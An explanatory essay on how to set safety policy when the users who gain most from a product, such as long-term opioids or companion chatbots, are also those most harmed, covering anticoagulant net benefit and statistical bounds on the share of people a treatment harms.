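# Safety policy when the users who gain most are also those most harmed

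## The problem and the terms it needs

Some products and treatments can do people in great need both the most good and the most harm. Strong painkillers are a long-studied example. Companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, are a recent one. The obvious safety rule in both cases is to take the product away from these users, but that also takes away help they may not find elsewhere.

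Two invented but ordinary cases show the difficulty. A woman of 52 has had back pain for nine years and depression for most of that time. Exercise and milder drugs did little for her. She now takes a daily opioid dose equal in strength to 120 milligrams of morphine, which lets her hold a part-time job but also puts her at considerable risk of overdose. *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy?* (Huber, Robinson and colleagues, 2016) describes a group of 9,940 patients on long-term opioids who had 51 overdoses and six deaths. Patients taking more than 100 milligrams a day overdosed at a rate of 1.8% a year. Her combination of pain and depression is common among people on these drugs. In *Differences in opioid prescribing in low back pain patients*, an analysis of a national US sample, patients who screened positive for depression were more than twice as likely as others to get an opioid,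 and they received twice the yearly dose.

The other case is a man of 30 who lives alone in a city where he knows nobody. He talks to a chatbot for two hours every night. He sleeps better afterwards, he has told it things he has told no one else, and he has stopped answering the few invitations he gets. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, described much the same mixture of comfort and distress. Venting to an AI made this person sad because "it feels like I have no one else." As with depression and opioids, need and heavy use tend to go together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use AI more heavily.

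Both are high-need users, meaning people whose pain, loneliness, illness or lack of other help gives them more to gain from a product than most users have. A rule that removes the product protects them from its harm but also takes away its largest benefit, while leaving the product alone preserves both. In *Synthetic companions, real risks*, a commentary on boys and young men, Gill (2025) calls this pattern a "vulnerability paradox" and likens companion chatbots to painkillers for loneliness.

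People in severe pain have a lot of room for relief, but they don't necessarily get more relief from opioids. *Chronic pain diagnoses and opioid dispensings among insured individuals* cites evidence that opioids relieve pain less well in people with mental illness, who also run a higher risk of addiction. The long-run benefit is doubtful even for patients in general. In *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) found very limited evidence that opioids help beyond a year, since most placebo-controlled trials had lasted less than six weeks. So the woman's report that the drug keeps her working is evidence that it helps her, but nobody has tested what her life would be like without it.

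### Opioids and companion chatbots

Opioids are a family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone, fentanyl and heroin. They act on receptors in the brain and spinal cord that dampen pain, and some of the same receptors help to control breathing. With regular use the body adapts, so the same dose has less effect, which doctors call tolerance, and stopping suddenly causes withdrawal, with sweating, cramps, anxiety and often worse pain. This is opioid dependence in the physical sense, and most people who take opioids daily for long enough develop it. Addiction, or opioid use disorder, is a different condition, in which someone cannot control their use and continues despite serious damage. Huber and colleagues cite a review's figure of 3.27% for abuse or addiction among chronic-pain patients on long-term opioids.

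An opioid overdose can kill within minutes by slowing breathing until the brain runs short of oxygen. Each patient's risk of dying this way is low, but it adds up to many deaths across a population. In *Sex Differences in Dose Escalation and Overdose Death during Chronic Opioid Therapy*, a 13-year study, one in every 550 patients on long-term opioids died of an opioid-related cause, and one in 55 moved up to a high dose.

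A companion chatbot is any AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not a company built it for that. Replika and Character.AI were built for this purpose, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants that become companions when people confide in them. In *AI Companions*, written with researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, Linthicum (2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category." The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) draws the same conclusion for lawmakers in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, arguing that the risks come from the underlying language models and their design. A rule that covers only apps sold as companions would therefore miss the man of 30 if he talks to a general assistant instead.

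Estimates of the number of such users depend on the question asked. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 what they ever use chatbots for, 10% named emotional support or advice and 4% named companionship. Some companion apps have tens of millions of active users worldwide.

"Dependence" has a looser meaning for chatbots than for opioids. Researchers use it to mean that a person relies on a chatbot emotionally, finds it hard to stop using it, or feels distress when it changes or disappears. Chatbot use also has no direct counterpart to an overdose. In the most serious cases, the harm comes from what the person does during or after a conversation, as in the suicide of a 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI.

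### Why protecting the vulnerable few fails here

Many safety rules rest on a bargain. A child-proof cap irritates every adult who opens the bottle and saves a small number of toddlers from poisoning, and hardly anyone objects. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, gave the general idea a name, asymmetric paternalism: a rule should bring large benefits to people who would otherwise make costly mistakes, and should cost everyone else little or nothing. Leaving out the expense of running the rule and its effect on firms' profits, their test comes to

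*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

where *p* is the share of people who need protection, *B* is what each of them gains from the rule, and *C* is what the rule costs each of the others. The cap passes easily, because *B* is a child's life and *C* is a few seconds.

The cap also passes because the toddler had no use for the pills. High-need users do have a use for the product, so the rule's benefit to them is *B* = *H* − *G*, where *H* is the harm they escape and *G* is the help they lose. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, 50 of them high-need. On a common scale, a ban would spare each high-need user a harm of 10 and take from each of the other 950 a small pleasure worth 0.2. With these invented numbers, whether the ban does more good than harm depends on *G*.

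| Help each high-need user loses (*G*) | Ban's effect on the 50 | Ban's effect on the 950 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +500 | −190 | +310 |
| 5 | +250 | −190 | +60 |
| 8 | +100 | −190 | −90 |
| 12 | −100 | −190 | −290 |

The top row is the case of the child-proof cap, and anyone who looks only at harm to high-need users will think their own case belongs there. In the row where *G* is 8, the product does high-need users more harm than good, but a ban still comes out worse than no ban because its small benefit to the 50 high-need users is smaller than the combined losses of the other 950. A large benefit to high-need users isn't enough to rule out a ban either, since the ban still comes out better than no ban when *G* is 5.

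Measurement error makes this harder, because when *H* and *G* are both large, a modest error in either can reverse the sign of *H* − *G*. In the row where *H* is 10 and *G* is 8, if each estimate is off by up to a fifth, the true value of *H* − *G* could be anywhere from −1.6 to +5.6, so a regulator could not tell whether the ban helps or hurts the people it is meant to protect. Subtracting *G* from *H* also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which many ethicists dispute.

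### Gain and harm in one person, or spread over a group

The statement that the people who gain most are also those most harmed can describe two different situations.

Sometimes each person receives both the gain and the harm. The tablets that ease the woman's back also make her body dependent on them. Something similar seems to happen with chatbots. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, participants tended to show feelings of dependency when the chatbot was a source of support. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes work by Liu and colleagues, who sorted companion users into types. One type, "satisfied dependents", reports less loneliness but also scores higher on problematic use. We can't tell from those scores whether the chatbot caused either, since people who were less lonely to begin with might enjoy it more. The gain and the harm may also arrive at different times. A researcher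 interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness for a while but lacks what a person needs in the long run.

In other cases, some people in a group gain and others end up worse off, and nobody can tell beforehand who will be who. Huber and colleagues describe many patients who stay on low doses of opioids for years with their pain under control and their jobs and friendships intact, while others come to serious harm. Doctors have questionnaires for identifying patients likely to misuse opioids, but Huber and colleagues point out that these give the impression that everyone who passes is an equally good candidate. In 2016 they knew of no measure that identified the patients who would benefit. Research on chatbots shows a similar mix of outcomes. *CoMPASS* (2026),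 a test of how language models respond to users' attachment, cites studies that link the use of companion chatbots to more loneliness on average and describe a subgroup whose emotional dependence grows. Some Replika users in these studies credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

The two situations can have the same average effect but need different remedies. Imagine 100 lonely people who each gain 5 from a chatbot's company and lose 5 through dependence on it, and another 100 of whom 50 only gain 5 and 50 only lose 5. The average effect is zero in both groups. Sorting the people in the first group would achieve nothing because they are all alike. They would benefit from a change to the product that keeps the comfort and reduces the dependence, or from enough honest information for each of them to decide whether the comfort justifies the dependence. In the second group, a perfect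 test would make it possible to let the 50 who gain keep the chatbot and steer the other 50 away, raising the total from zero to 250. Without such a test, any single rule for the second group sacrifices some people's welfare for that of others, which raises a moral question that a trade-off within one person's life does not.

Overdose fits both descriptions. Before any overdose happens, every patient on a high dose bears some risk of it along with the relief. Afterwards, a few have died and the rest have not. A doctor talking to one patient will tend to describe overdose as a risk that all such patients share, while an official reading death statistics will see it as a harm that fell on a few.

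### Harm to other people

A product can also endanger people other than its user, which is a separate problem. Patients often use only a small part of the opioids they receive after surgery, and a relative or visitor may take the rest. Dowell and colleagues count this diversion as one reason for caution. Between 1999 and 2010, opioid prescribing in the United States rose fourfold, and overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose about as much. Those deaths include people who took pills meant for someone else.

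A limit on prescribing might be right because it protects people who are not patients, even if it left every patient worse off. Its defenders would then have to argue that protecting one person justifies a loss to another. They could not also count deaths among non-patients as evidence that the limit is good for patients.

In practice, patients and third parties are harder to separate. Dowell and colleagues report that 64.6% of Americans who misused prescription opioids in 2020 gave relief of physical pain as the main reason for the latest occasion, while only 11.3% said they wanted to feel good or get high. Misuse here means taking someone else's pills or taking one's own in a way no doctor had directed. Many of the people who take diverted pills are probably high-need users themselves.

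### Three ways to respond

A blanket restriction is a single limit or ban for everyone in a broad class. The legal drinking age, for example, treats a careful 17-year-old and a reckless one alike. About half of US states cap a first opioid prescription for short-term pain at seven days or less. The chatbot company Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, and Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that young users then filled forums with grief over losing the only one who listened. Blanket restrictions are easy to administer and require knowing only a person's dose or age. Gill objects that a US bill to ban AI companions for all minors would also cut off help when a young person most needs it.

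Adaptive treatment adjusts access, safeguards or replies to what is known about the individual, and changes as that knowledge changes, as when a doctor adjusts a patient's blood-pressure pills after each reading. Dowell and colleagues want opioid care to work this way, and they object that legislators, insurers and pharmacies turned an earlier guideline's flexible advice into rigid limits that harmed patients. Tapering, or reducing a drug dose in steps, can be adaptive or part of a blanket restriction. It is adaptive when the doctor slows or halts the reduction because the patient is doing badly, and part of a blanket restriction when a fixed threshold sets the pace whether or not the patient agrees. Judging people individually can also be unfair. In one study that Dowell and colleagues cite, clinicians who saw signs of misuse were substantially more likely to stop opioids for Black patients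 than for White ones.

Harm reduction lowers the damage from a risky activity without requiring the person to give it up, as seat belts do for driving. For opioids, the standard example is naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose if someone gives it in time. At least 17 US states have laws that require or recommend prescribing it with opioids to high-risk patients. Similarly, part of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, requires companies to offer users in crisis a way to get support while leaving the chatbot available. Harm reduction can be combined with either of the other responses. The woman with back pain could have a doctor who reviews her dose every month and also keep naloxone at home, with someone in the house who knows how to use it.

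## Why need brings both benefit and harm

At least four processes can make the same people gain most from a product and suffer most from it. A single trait, such as old age, may raise both the benefit and the danger of a drug. Severe need may lead to larger doses. Some people may respond more strongly than others to both good and bad experiences. And a person with no alternatives has more to gain from a product and more to lose when it fails. The distinction matters because a doctor can change some causes of harm, such as a high dose, but not others, such as a patient's age.

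### One cause behind both

Atrial fibrillation is a common disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. Blood can pool there and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, cut the risk of such strokes by about 65%, according to *Cerebral Microbleeds on Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Anticoagulant-Associated Intracerebral Hemorrhage Risk*. They also make bleeding more likely. The most feared kind, bleeding inside the skull, kills or severely disables up to 75% of the patients who suffer it on these drugs.

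Doctors estimate the two risks with two checklists. CHA2DS2-VASc predicts strokes in patients who take no anticoagulant, and HAS-BLED predicts bleeding. These are the main items on each, as described in *Changes of antithrombotic prescription in atrial fibrillation patients with acute coronary syndrome*:

| Item | Points for stroke risk | Points for bleeding risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 from 65, 2 from 75 | 1 over 65 |
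| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke | 2 | 1 |
| Heart failure, diabetes, diseased blood vessels | 1 each | none |
| Kidney disease, liver disease, earlier bleeding, unstable clotting tests, heavy drinking, use of aspirin-like drugs | none | 1 each |

A man of 78 with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 5 for stroke and 3 for bleeding, and all eight points come from the same three facts about him. His doctor needs to know which risk matters more. Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, put both on one scale for warfarin, the standard anticoagulant at the time:

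net clinical benefit = (strokes without warfarin − strokes with warfarin) − 1.5 × (brain bleeds with warfarin − brain bleeds without warfarin)

All four quantities are yearly rates, and "strokes" includes clots that lodge elsewhere in the body. The weight of 1.5 reflects a judgment that a brain bleed is usually worse than a clot. Among 13,559 patients, the net benefit was 0.68% a year, or about seven strokes avoided per 1,000 patients after subtracting the weighted bleeds. The net benefit was essentially zero in patients who scored 0 or 1 on CHADS2, an older and simpler stroke score, and 2.22% a year in those who scored 4 to 6. The pattern was the same when Singer and colleagues changed the weight to 1 or 2.

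Suppose a hypothetical drug prevents 65% of strokes but doubles the rate of brain bleeds, and that a bleed counts as 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. A low-risk patient has a 1% chance of a stroke each year and a 0.4% chance of a bleed. The drug lowers their stroke risk by 0.65 percentage points and raises their bleeding risk by 0.4, which is weighted to 0.6, so the benefit and harm nearly cancel. A high-risk patient has an 8% chance of a stroke and a 1% chance of a bleed. The drug lowers their stroke risk by 5.2 points and raises their bleeding risk by 1, which is weighted to 1.5, for a net gain of 3.7. The high-risk patient gets far more net benefit from the drug, even though it adds two and a half times as much bleeding risk for them.

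Patients taking warfarin for atrial fibrillation follow this pattern. Friberg, Rosenqvist and Lip (2012) studied 182,678 Swedes with the condition in *Net Clinical Benefit of Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*. The American College of Cardiology (2014), in a review under the same title, notes that stroke risk rose faster than bleeding risk as patients' stroke or bleeding scores went up. The patients with the highest bleeding scores were therefore among those who gained most, with up to 12 fewer strokes and bleeds per 100 patient-years. In *Net clinical benefit of warfarin in individuals with atrial fibrillation*, the yearly net benefit per 100 patients rose from −0.3 at a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 0 to 2.2 at a score of 4 and 7.7 at a score of 6.

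Doctors nevertheless often withhold anticoagulants from patients who might bleed. In *Contemporary patients with atrial fibrillation are not anticoagulated despite risks of stroke*, Kakkar, Bonaca and colleagues (2026) asked why 704 high-risk patients in 12 countries were not taking anticoagulants. The most common main reasons were an earlier serious bleed (18.7%), the patient's refusal (17.6%) and a condition that makes bleeding more likely (17.1%).

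*Low-Dose Edoxaban in Very Elderly Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (2020) reports a randomized trial of 984 Japanese patients aged 80 or over whom doctors considered unsuitable for normal doses of anticoagulants. Half took a quarter of the standard dose of edoxaban, a newer anticoagulant, and half took a placebo. The yearly rate of strokes and other clots was 2.3% on the drug and 6.7% on placebo. The rate of major bleeding was 3.3% on the drug and 1.8% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance, and death rates hardly differed. Daiichi Sankyo, which makes edoxaban, funded the trial. A rule against anticoagulants for everyone with a high bleeding risk would therefore have denied these patients a large benefit, although the dose that helped them was much smaller than usual.

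Whether treatment helps can also depend on the drug. *Direct oral anticoagulants in very elderly and high-bleeding-risk patients with atrial fibrillation* (Go, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared treated and untreated Koreans aged 80 or over. Patients on newer anticoagulants had a 7% lower combined risk of stroke, major bleeding or death than untreated patients, while those on warfarin had a 9% higher risk. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, found some of warfarin's largest benefits in people over 85. The findings may differ partly because the teams counted different outcomes. Singer's formula leaves out bleeding outside the brain. *Net clinical benefit of oral anticoagulants in Asian patients with atrial fibrillation* criticizes this omission because such bleeds also put many patients in hospital.

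### Greater need, higher dose

An old man with atrial fibrillation bleeds easily because of his age, whereas part of the danger of opioids comes from treatment decisions. A patient with severe pain and depression reports that the first dose isn't enough, so the doctor raises it. When tolerance develops and the pain returns, the doctor raises it again. Each increase is a reasonable response to suffering, but the patient ends up on a dose with a much greater risk of overdose.

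Sullivan and Howe, two US researchers on pain treatment, use the term "adverse selection" to describe how the riskiest opioids and doses go to the patients most likely to be harmed by them. The term comes from insurance, where the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy a policy.

*Adverse Selection?* (Rogers, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) looked for this pattern among 99,698 Australians aged 45 or over who had no history of cancer and received some form of social security. Participants filled in a health questionnaire, and the researchers followed their prescriptions for a year. About a fifth received an opioid. Long-term users took the equivalent of 59.4 milligrams of morphine a day on average, against 6.0 for people who used opioids only briefly. Of the long-term users, 8.8% had reported very high psychological distress, compared with 2.2% of people who got no opioids.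 After adjustment for age and sex, very distressed people were 4.4 times as likely as calm people to become long-term users.

When Rogers and colleagues adjusted for all 27 characteristics they had measured, that figure fell to 1.08, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Poor physical functioning was by far the strongest predictor, and people with the lowest functioning were still about seven times as likely as the fittest to be long-term users. Doctors may have been responding to disability, which tends to come with distress. But distress can also make people less active and more disabled, and if that happened here, the adjustment removed part of the effect it was supposed to measure. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they include no measure of how much pain people were in.

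Other studies that adjust for less find a stronger link with mental illness. *Chronic pain diagnoses and opioid dispensings among insured individuals* compares Americans with major depression to people of the same age and sex who had no mental illness. Of the depressed patients, 10.1% used opioids long term, against 2.4% of the others. Their odds of long-term use were still 2.6 times as high after adjustment for pain diagnoses, other illnesses and income. Bipolar disorder showed nearly as strong a link, but schizophrenia showed none. People with schizophrenia were also less likely to have a diagnosis of chronic pain after adjustment for other differences. Mental illness may therefore lead to more opioid use mainly where patients complain of pain and doctors record it.

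The evidence on dose is similar. *Factors associated with the prescribing of high-dose opioids in primary care* (Richards, Mahtani and colleagues, 2020) pooled six studies with 4.2 million patients, of whom 3.6% took at least 90 milligrams a day or a similarly high dose. Depression was 38% more common among high-dose patients than among other patients. High-dose patients were also about three times as likely to have a prescription for benzodiazepines, sedatives that can slow breathing further. The benzodiazepine estimate is uncertain, because it falls to about one and a half times without the two largest studies. Richards and colleagues suspect that biases in doctors' decisions explain some of the pattern.

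### Strong responses to good and bad conditions

Psychologists have long described some children as vulnerable. A baby who is easily upset, for example, may do worse than other babies in a harsh home. Belsky, Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn (2007), in *For Better and For Worse*, proposed that many such children are really more sensitive to their surroundings in general, so that they also do better than other children in a supportive home. This idea is called differential susceptibility. Invented well-being scores out of 100 show how it differs from plain vulnerability:

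| Home | Typical child | Vulnerable child | Susceptible child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Supportive | 60 | 60 | 80 |

In a good home, a vulnerable child catches up with the typical child, while a susceptible child overtakes the typical child. On a graph of well-being against the quality of the home, the lines for typical and susceptible children therefore cross, and researchers look for this crossover as the sign of differential susceptibility. Their samples need to include very good homes, because vulnerable and susceptible children could look exactly alike in a study of only harsh and ordinary ones.

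A crossover can also mislead. If irritable babies provoke harsher parenting, their temperament partly shapes their home environment, and researchers cannot treat the two as separate causes. Belsky and colleagues therefore set out a series of checks, including whether the trait is unrelated to the quality of the environment.

Researchers have tried several markers of susceptibility. *Differential susceptibility to the environment*, the introduction to a collection of studies, mentions strong reactions to stress, a tendency to negative emotion, and variation in DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor in the brain. The genetic findings have often failed to replicate. In 2011 Duncan and Keller reviewed the first decade of psychiatric studies on how single suspected genes interact with the environment. They found that 96% of the first reports were statistically significant, but only 27% of the attempts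 to repeat them were. In 2019 Border and colleagues tested the best-known suspected genes for depression in very large samples and found no support for them, alone or in combination with hardship. Evidence from children's temperament doesn't depend on these genes, so the general idea that some people are more susceptible to their environment could still be right.

If some users of a product are susceptible in this sense, they would gain more than other users from a well-made version and suffer more from a badly made one. Improving the product would then help them more than taking it away. But the theory is about how children develop, and applying it to adults who take a drug or talk to a chatbot is a guess. Researchers would also need to show that the susceptible people are the ones in need.

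### Having nothing else to turn to

How much a product helps someone depends on what they would have had instead. Two people might both have pain of 8 on a ten-point scale, which an opioid brings down to 5. One lives near a good physiotherapist who could have brought it down to 6, so the drug adds only 1 point of relief. The other lives hours from any clinic, so the drug adds 3. If the drug later stops working for both, the first can go to the physiotherapist and settle at 6, while the second returns to 8. The drug acts on their bodies in the same way, but the person without alternatives gains more from it and loses more when it stops working.

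The Australian cohort offers some evidence that scarce alternatives are linked to heavy use. Rogers and colleagues note that specialist pain services were very limited in the state at the time. More than half of long-term opioid users (56%) had household incomes below 20,000 Australian dollars, compared with 39% of people who received no opioids. Even after full adjustment, people in the regional areas closest to the cities were 28% more likely than city residents to use opioids long term. The adjusted difference between the poorest households and the next income group was smaller, at 11%.

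These figures measure who used the drugs, but not who felt better or came to harm. They could also reflect harder physical work in the countryside or differences between local doctors. The claim that people without alternatives suffer more when something goes wrong is mostly an inference, though a strong one in some cases. A patient who lives alone has nobody to give them naloxone, so the same tablets are more dangerous. A lonely person who confides only in a chatbot may have nobody to notice that the conversations are making things worse. Where people lack alternatives, a new pain clinic or social club would reduce both their dependence on the product and the harm when it fails.

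### When the overlap is an illusion

The overlap between the users who gain most and those most harmed is real only if the product itself causes both more benefit and more harm in high-need users than in others. Researchers and doctors usually see weaker evidence, which is that high-need users report great relief and have many bad outcomes.

The relief can be real without producing a lasting benefit. Suppose a patient's pain was 6 before she started on opioids. Two years later, her body has adapted, and the pain is 8 whenever a dose wears off and 6 again after the next tablet. She is right that each tablet takes away 2 points of pain, and she has good reason to dread a day without them. But she is no better off than before she started. The tablets are relieving a withdrawal that they caused, so her strong sense of benefit would be a sign of harm.

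The claim that high-need patients gain most is much better supported for anticoagulants than for high-dose opioids. Researchers have counted strokes in a randomized trial of anticoagulants. For high-dose opioids, Richards and colleagues cite an overview of research on chronic pain by Cochrane, a network of medical reviewers, that found no usable data.

People can easily blame a product for a risk its users already faced. In the trial of low-dose edoxaban, the rate of major bleeds was 3.3% a year in the treated group and 1.8% in the placebo group, so more than half of the bleeding in the treated group would probably have happened without the drug. The untreated patients whom Kakkar and colleagues followed had 2.2 major bleeds per 100 person-years. A high HAS-BLED score means that a patient is likely to bleed, but it does not measure how much extra bleeding a drug will cause. That is why Singer's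 formula subtracts the bleeds without warfarin from the bleeds with it. The same subtraction is needed for suicides among people who use companion chatbots, since many of these users were at high risk before they began.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because the two groups differ from the start. In the Swedish study, patients on warfarin bled less than those who never took it (1.9% a year against 2.7%), even though warfarin doesn't prevent bleeding. Doctors probably gave it to healthier patients and withheld it from those they expected to bleed. This selection makes a drug look safer than it is, and the American College of Cardiology warns that it may have inflated the study's estimate of net benefit.

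With opioids, the bias tends to go in the opposite direction, because people who are already disabled and distressed are more likely to take them. A simple comparison would then count some of the misery that led to the prescription as an effect of the drug. In the Australian study, people completed the questionnaire before the year of prescriptions, so those prescriptions can't have caused the distress they reported, although earlier ones might have.

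How a study defines a user can change the risk it finds. In *Criterion validity and divergent risk profiles of long-term opioid therapy*, Hurley, Guth and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of identifying long-term opioid patients in US insurance records, at least 90 days of continuous prescriptions and a doctor's diagnostic code for long-term use. The two methods picked out largely different people. In Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, the prescription group had 29% lower odds of a later addiction diagnosis than the code group. In Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, the prescription group had three times the odds of the code group.

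## What trials can show about who gains and who is harmed

A randomized trial avoids the initial differences between users and non-users by letting chance decide who gets access to a product. If enough people take part, the two groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the product. They then know the product's average effect, but not how many people it harmed.

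### Two possible outcomes for each person

Suppose researchers will check in a year whether a 30-year-old man who talks to a chatbot every night is doing well or badly, by some agreed standard. He has one outcome if he keeps the chatbot and one if he spends that year without it, and the two may be the same. Statisticians call these his potential outcomes, and the effect of the chatbot on him is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, because he lives the year only once. Taking the chatbot away the year after wouldn't reveal the missing outcome, because by then he might have a new job or new friends, or the first year might have changed him.

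When an outcome is either good or bad, people fall into four groups. Some would do well with or without the product, and some would do badly either way. The product helps those who would do well only with it and harms those who would do well only without it. The fraction negatively affected (FNA) is the share of people harmed. The average effect is the mean difference in outcome between people given access and people not given it, which here equals the share helped minus the share harmed. A subgroup effect, or conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect among people who share observed traits, such as living alone.

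A trial can measure average and subgroup effects, but two groups with the same effect can have very different fractions negatively affected (FNAs). *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical drug that benefits 80% of one group of patients and harms the other 20%. In a second group it benefits 60% and harms nobody. The subgroup effect is 0.60 in both, and a trial might produce identical data for them. In the first group, 20% survive without the drug and 80% survive with it. The second group would have the same survival rates if 20% of its patients survived either way and 20% died either way.

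### How many people could be harmed

Trial data do rule out some values of FNA. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives the narrowest range that the data allow. For people with given traits, let *m*₀ be the chance of a good outcome without access and *m*₁ the chance with access. Everyone the product harms would have done well without it, so they make up at most *m*₀ of the group. They also do badly with it, so they make up at most 1 − *m*₁. The smaller of these two numbers is the upper limit. If fewer people do well with access than without it, the product must have harmed at least *m*₀ − *m*₁ of them. Averaging over everyone's traits gives

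lowest possible FNA = average of max(0, *m*₀ − *m*₁)

highest possible FNA = average of min(*m*₀, 1 − *m*₁)

A larger trial would locate these two limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together. Kallus proves that the data determine FNA exactly only if people with the same traits would all have the same outcome with access or would all have the same outcome without it. If every untreated patient dies, for example, a treatment can't cause any additional deaths. Traits almost never predict outcomes that well.

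The following figures are for an invented product. The trial compares low-need and high-need users, then splits the high-need users into equal halves, A and B, based on a measured trait.

| Group | Good outcome without access | Good outcome with access | Subgroup effect | Possible FNA in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-need users | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 0 to 0.09 |
| All high-need users | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0 to 0.45 |
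| High-need, half A | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| High-need, half B | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.15 to 0.50 |

High-need users gain five times as much as low-need users on average. Before the split, the data are consistent with the product harming no high-need users, or harming 45% of them and helping 50%. The split narrows the possible share harmed to between 7.5% and 37.5% of all high-need users, the averages of the limits for A and B. The lower limit rises because A's gains no longer cancel out B's losses. The upper limit falls because the product can harm at most 25% of A, the share who do badly with access, and at most 50% of B, the share who would do well without it. Splitting by further traits would narrow the range again if those traits helped to predict outcomes, and would otherwise leave it unchanged.

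If nine users in ten were low-need, the average effect over all users would be +0.014, a small improvement. A company that looked only at this figure would miss the harm to the one user in 20 who belonged to B, where the chance of doing well fell from 50% to 35%.

Kallus found hidden losses of this kind in data from a randomized trial of job counselling in France. He estimated that switching from privately run to publicly run counselling would raise the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points, although the trial could not rule out that it made no difference. The lowest possible fraction negatively affected (FNA) was zero when he ignored people's traits. When he accounted for traits such as age, education and work history, it was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work with private counselling would therefore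 have stayed unemployed with public counselling.

### A ban, open access or access for some

The split also changes which policy is best for the hypothetical high-need users. Under a ban, 50% of them do well, compared with 55% under open access. Giving access only to A raises this to 62.5%, the average of A's 75% with the product and B's 50% without it.

Open access therefore does better on average than a ban, although it harms at least 75 of the 1,000. Access for A alone does better than either, but it depends on a test for who is in A, and real tests are imperfect. Even a perfect test for the trait would not identify which individuals the product harms. Up to 125 people in A could still be worse off with access, and up to 175 people in B could lose a product that would have helped them. How to weigh the people harmed against those who gain is a moral question that can't be settled by the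 trial results.

### Estimating the range from real data

Real trials record many traits, and few participants share the same combination of them. In *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, Liang and Wu (2025) show that researchers need at most four groups. Each person has a chance of doing well with access, badly with access, well without it and badly without it. Grouping people by which of these four chances is largest gives the same range for FNA as using a separate group for every combination of traits. In the example, A's largest chance is doing well with access (0.75) and B's is doing badly with access (0.65). Low-need users could be pooled with A without widening the range.

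Since nobody knows these chances in advance, Liang and Wu train a machine-learning model on half of the participants to predict them. They use its predictions to sort the other half into groups, count the actual outcomes there, and then swap the halves. In a large enough trial, a poor model widens the range but doesn't make it wrong. Putting a model's predictions straight into the formulas is riskier. In simulated trials of 500 people where the treatment harmed only 0.1%, one common prediction method gave an average range of 2.5% to 11.7%. When Liang and Wu used the same method only to sort people, the range was 0.1% to 15.2%.

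They also applied their approach to a trial that compared two HIV drugs together with one of them alone. A good outcome was a rise in the patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after about 20 weeks. The combination increased the share of patients with a good outcome by 11.9 percentage points. When the analysis ignored patients' traits, the share harmed could be anywhere from zero to 43.6%. One model that used traits narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. The lower limit is too close to zero to be good evidence that the combination harmed anyone, and the upper limit means that nearly a third of patients could have been harmed.

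To get a narrower range, researchers have to assume something about outcomes they can't observe. Wu and colleagues argue that patients who would do well without treatment are usually more likely to do well with it, because good health helps either way. If so, at most *m*₀(1 − *m*₁) of a group can be harmed. For the invented high-need users, this lowers the upper limit from 0.375 to 0.225. Wu and colleagues also studied 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the artery that leads to the lungs. With this assumption, the procedure harmed between 7.4% and 20.7% of patients, compared with an upper limit of 29.0% without it. The study was not randomized, so these figures also depend on how well the analysis adjusted for differences between the patients.

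The assumption could fail for companion chatbots. If a chatbot does the most damage to people who would have done well without it, because they would have gone out and made friends, the true FNA could be higher than 0.225. The lower limit of zero for A is probably too optimistic, because under Wu and colleagues' formula the product harms nobody in A only if the correlation between outcomes with and without it is 0.58, the highest value the figures allow.

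Another approach is to combine trials. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, assume that people who would do well without treatment have the same chance of doing well with it in every trial, and that the same is true of people who would do badly without it. Suppose 40% of untreated people and 50% of treated people do well in one trial, while 60% of both groups do well in another. Only one pair of chances fits both trials: with treatment, 80% of those who would have done well without it still do well, as do 30% of the rest. FNA is then 8% in the first trial and 12% in the second, even though the average effect in the second is zero. Randomization doesn't guarantee the assumption, which can fail if, for example, patients in one trial get better supportive care. With three or more trials, researchers can check whether one pair of chances fits them all, though a good fit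 doesn't prove the assumption.

### How much the worst-affected lose

FNA measures how many people a product harms but not how much each person loses. This matters for outcomes that vary by degree, such as a loneliness score. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) uses the average effect among the worst-affected share of people, such as the tenth who lose most. Investors use the same measure, called conditional value at risk, for the average loss in the worst cases.

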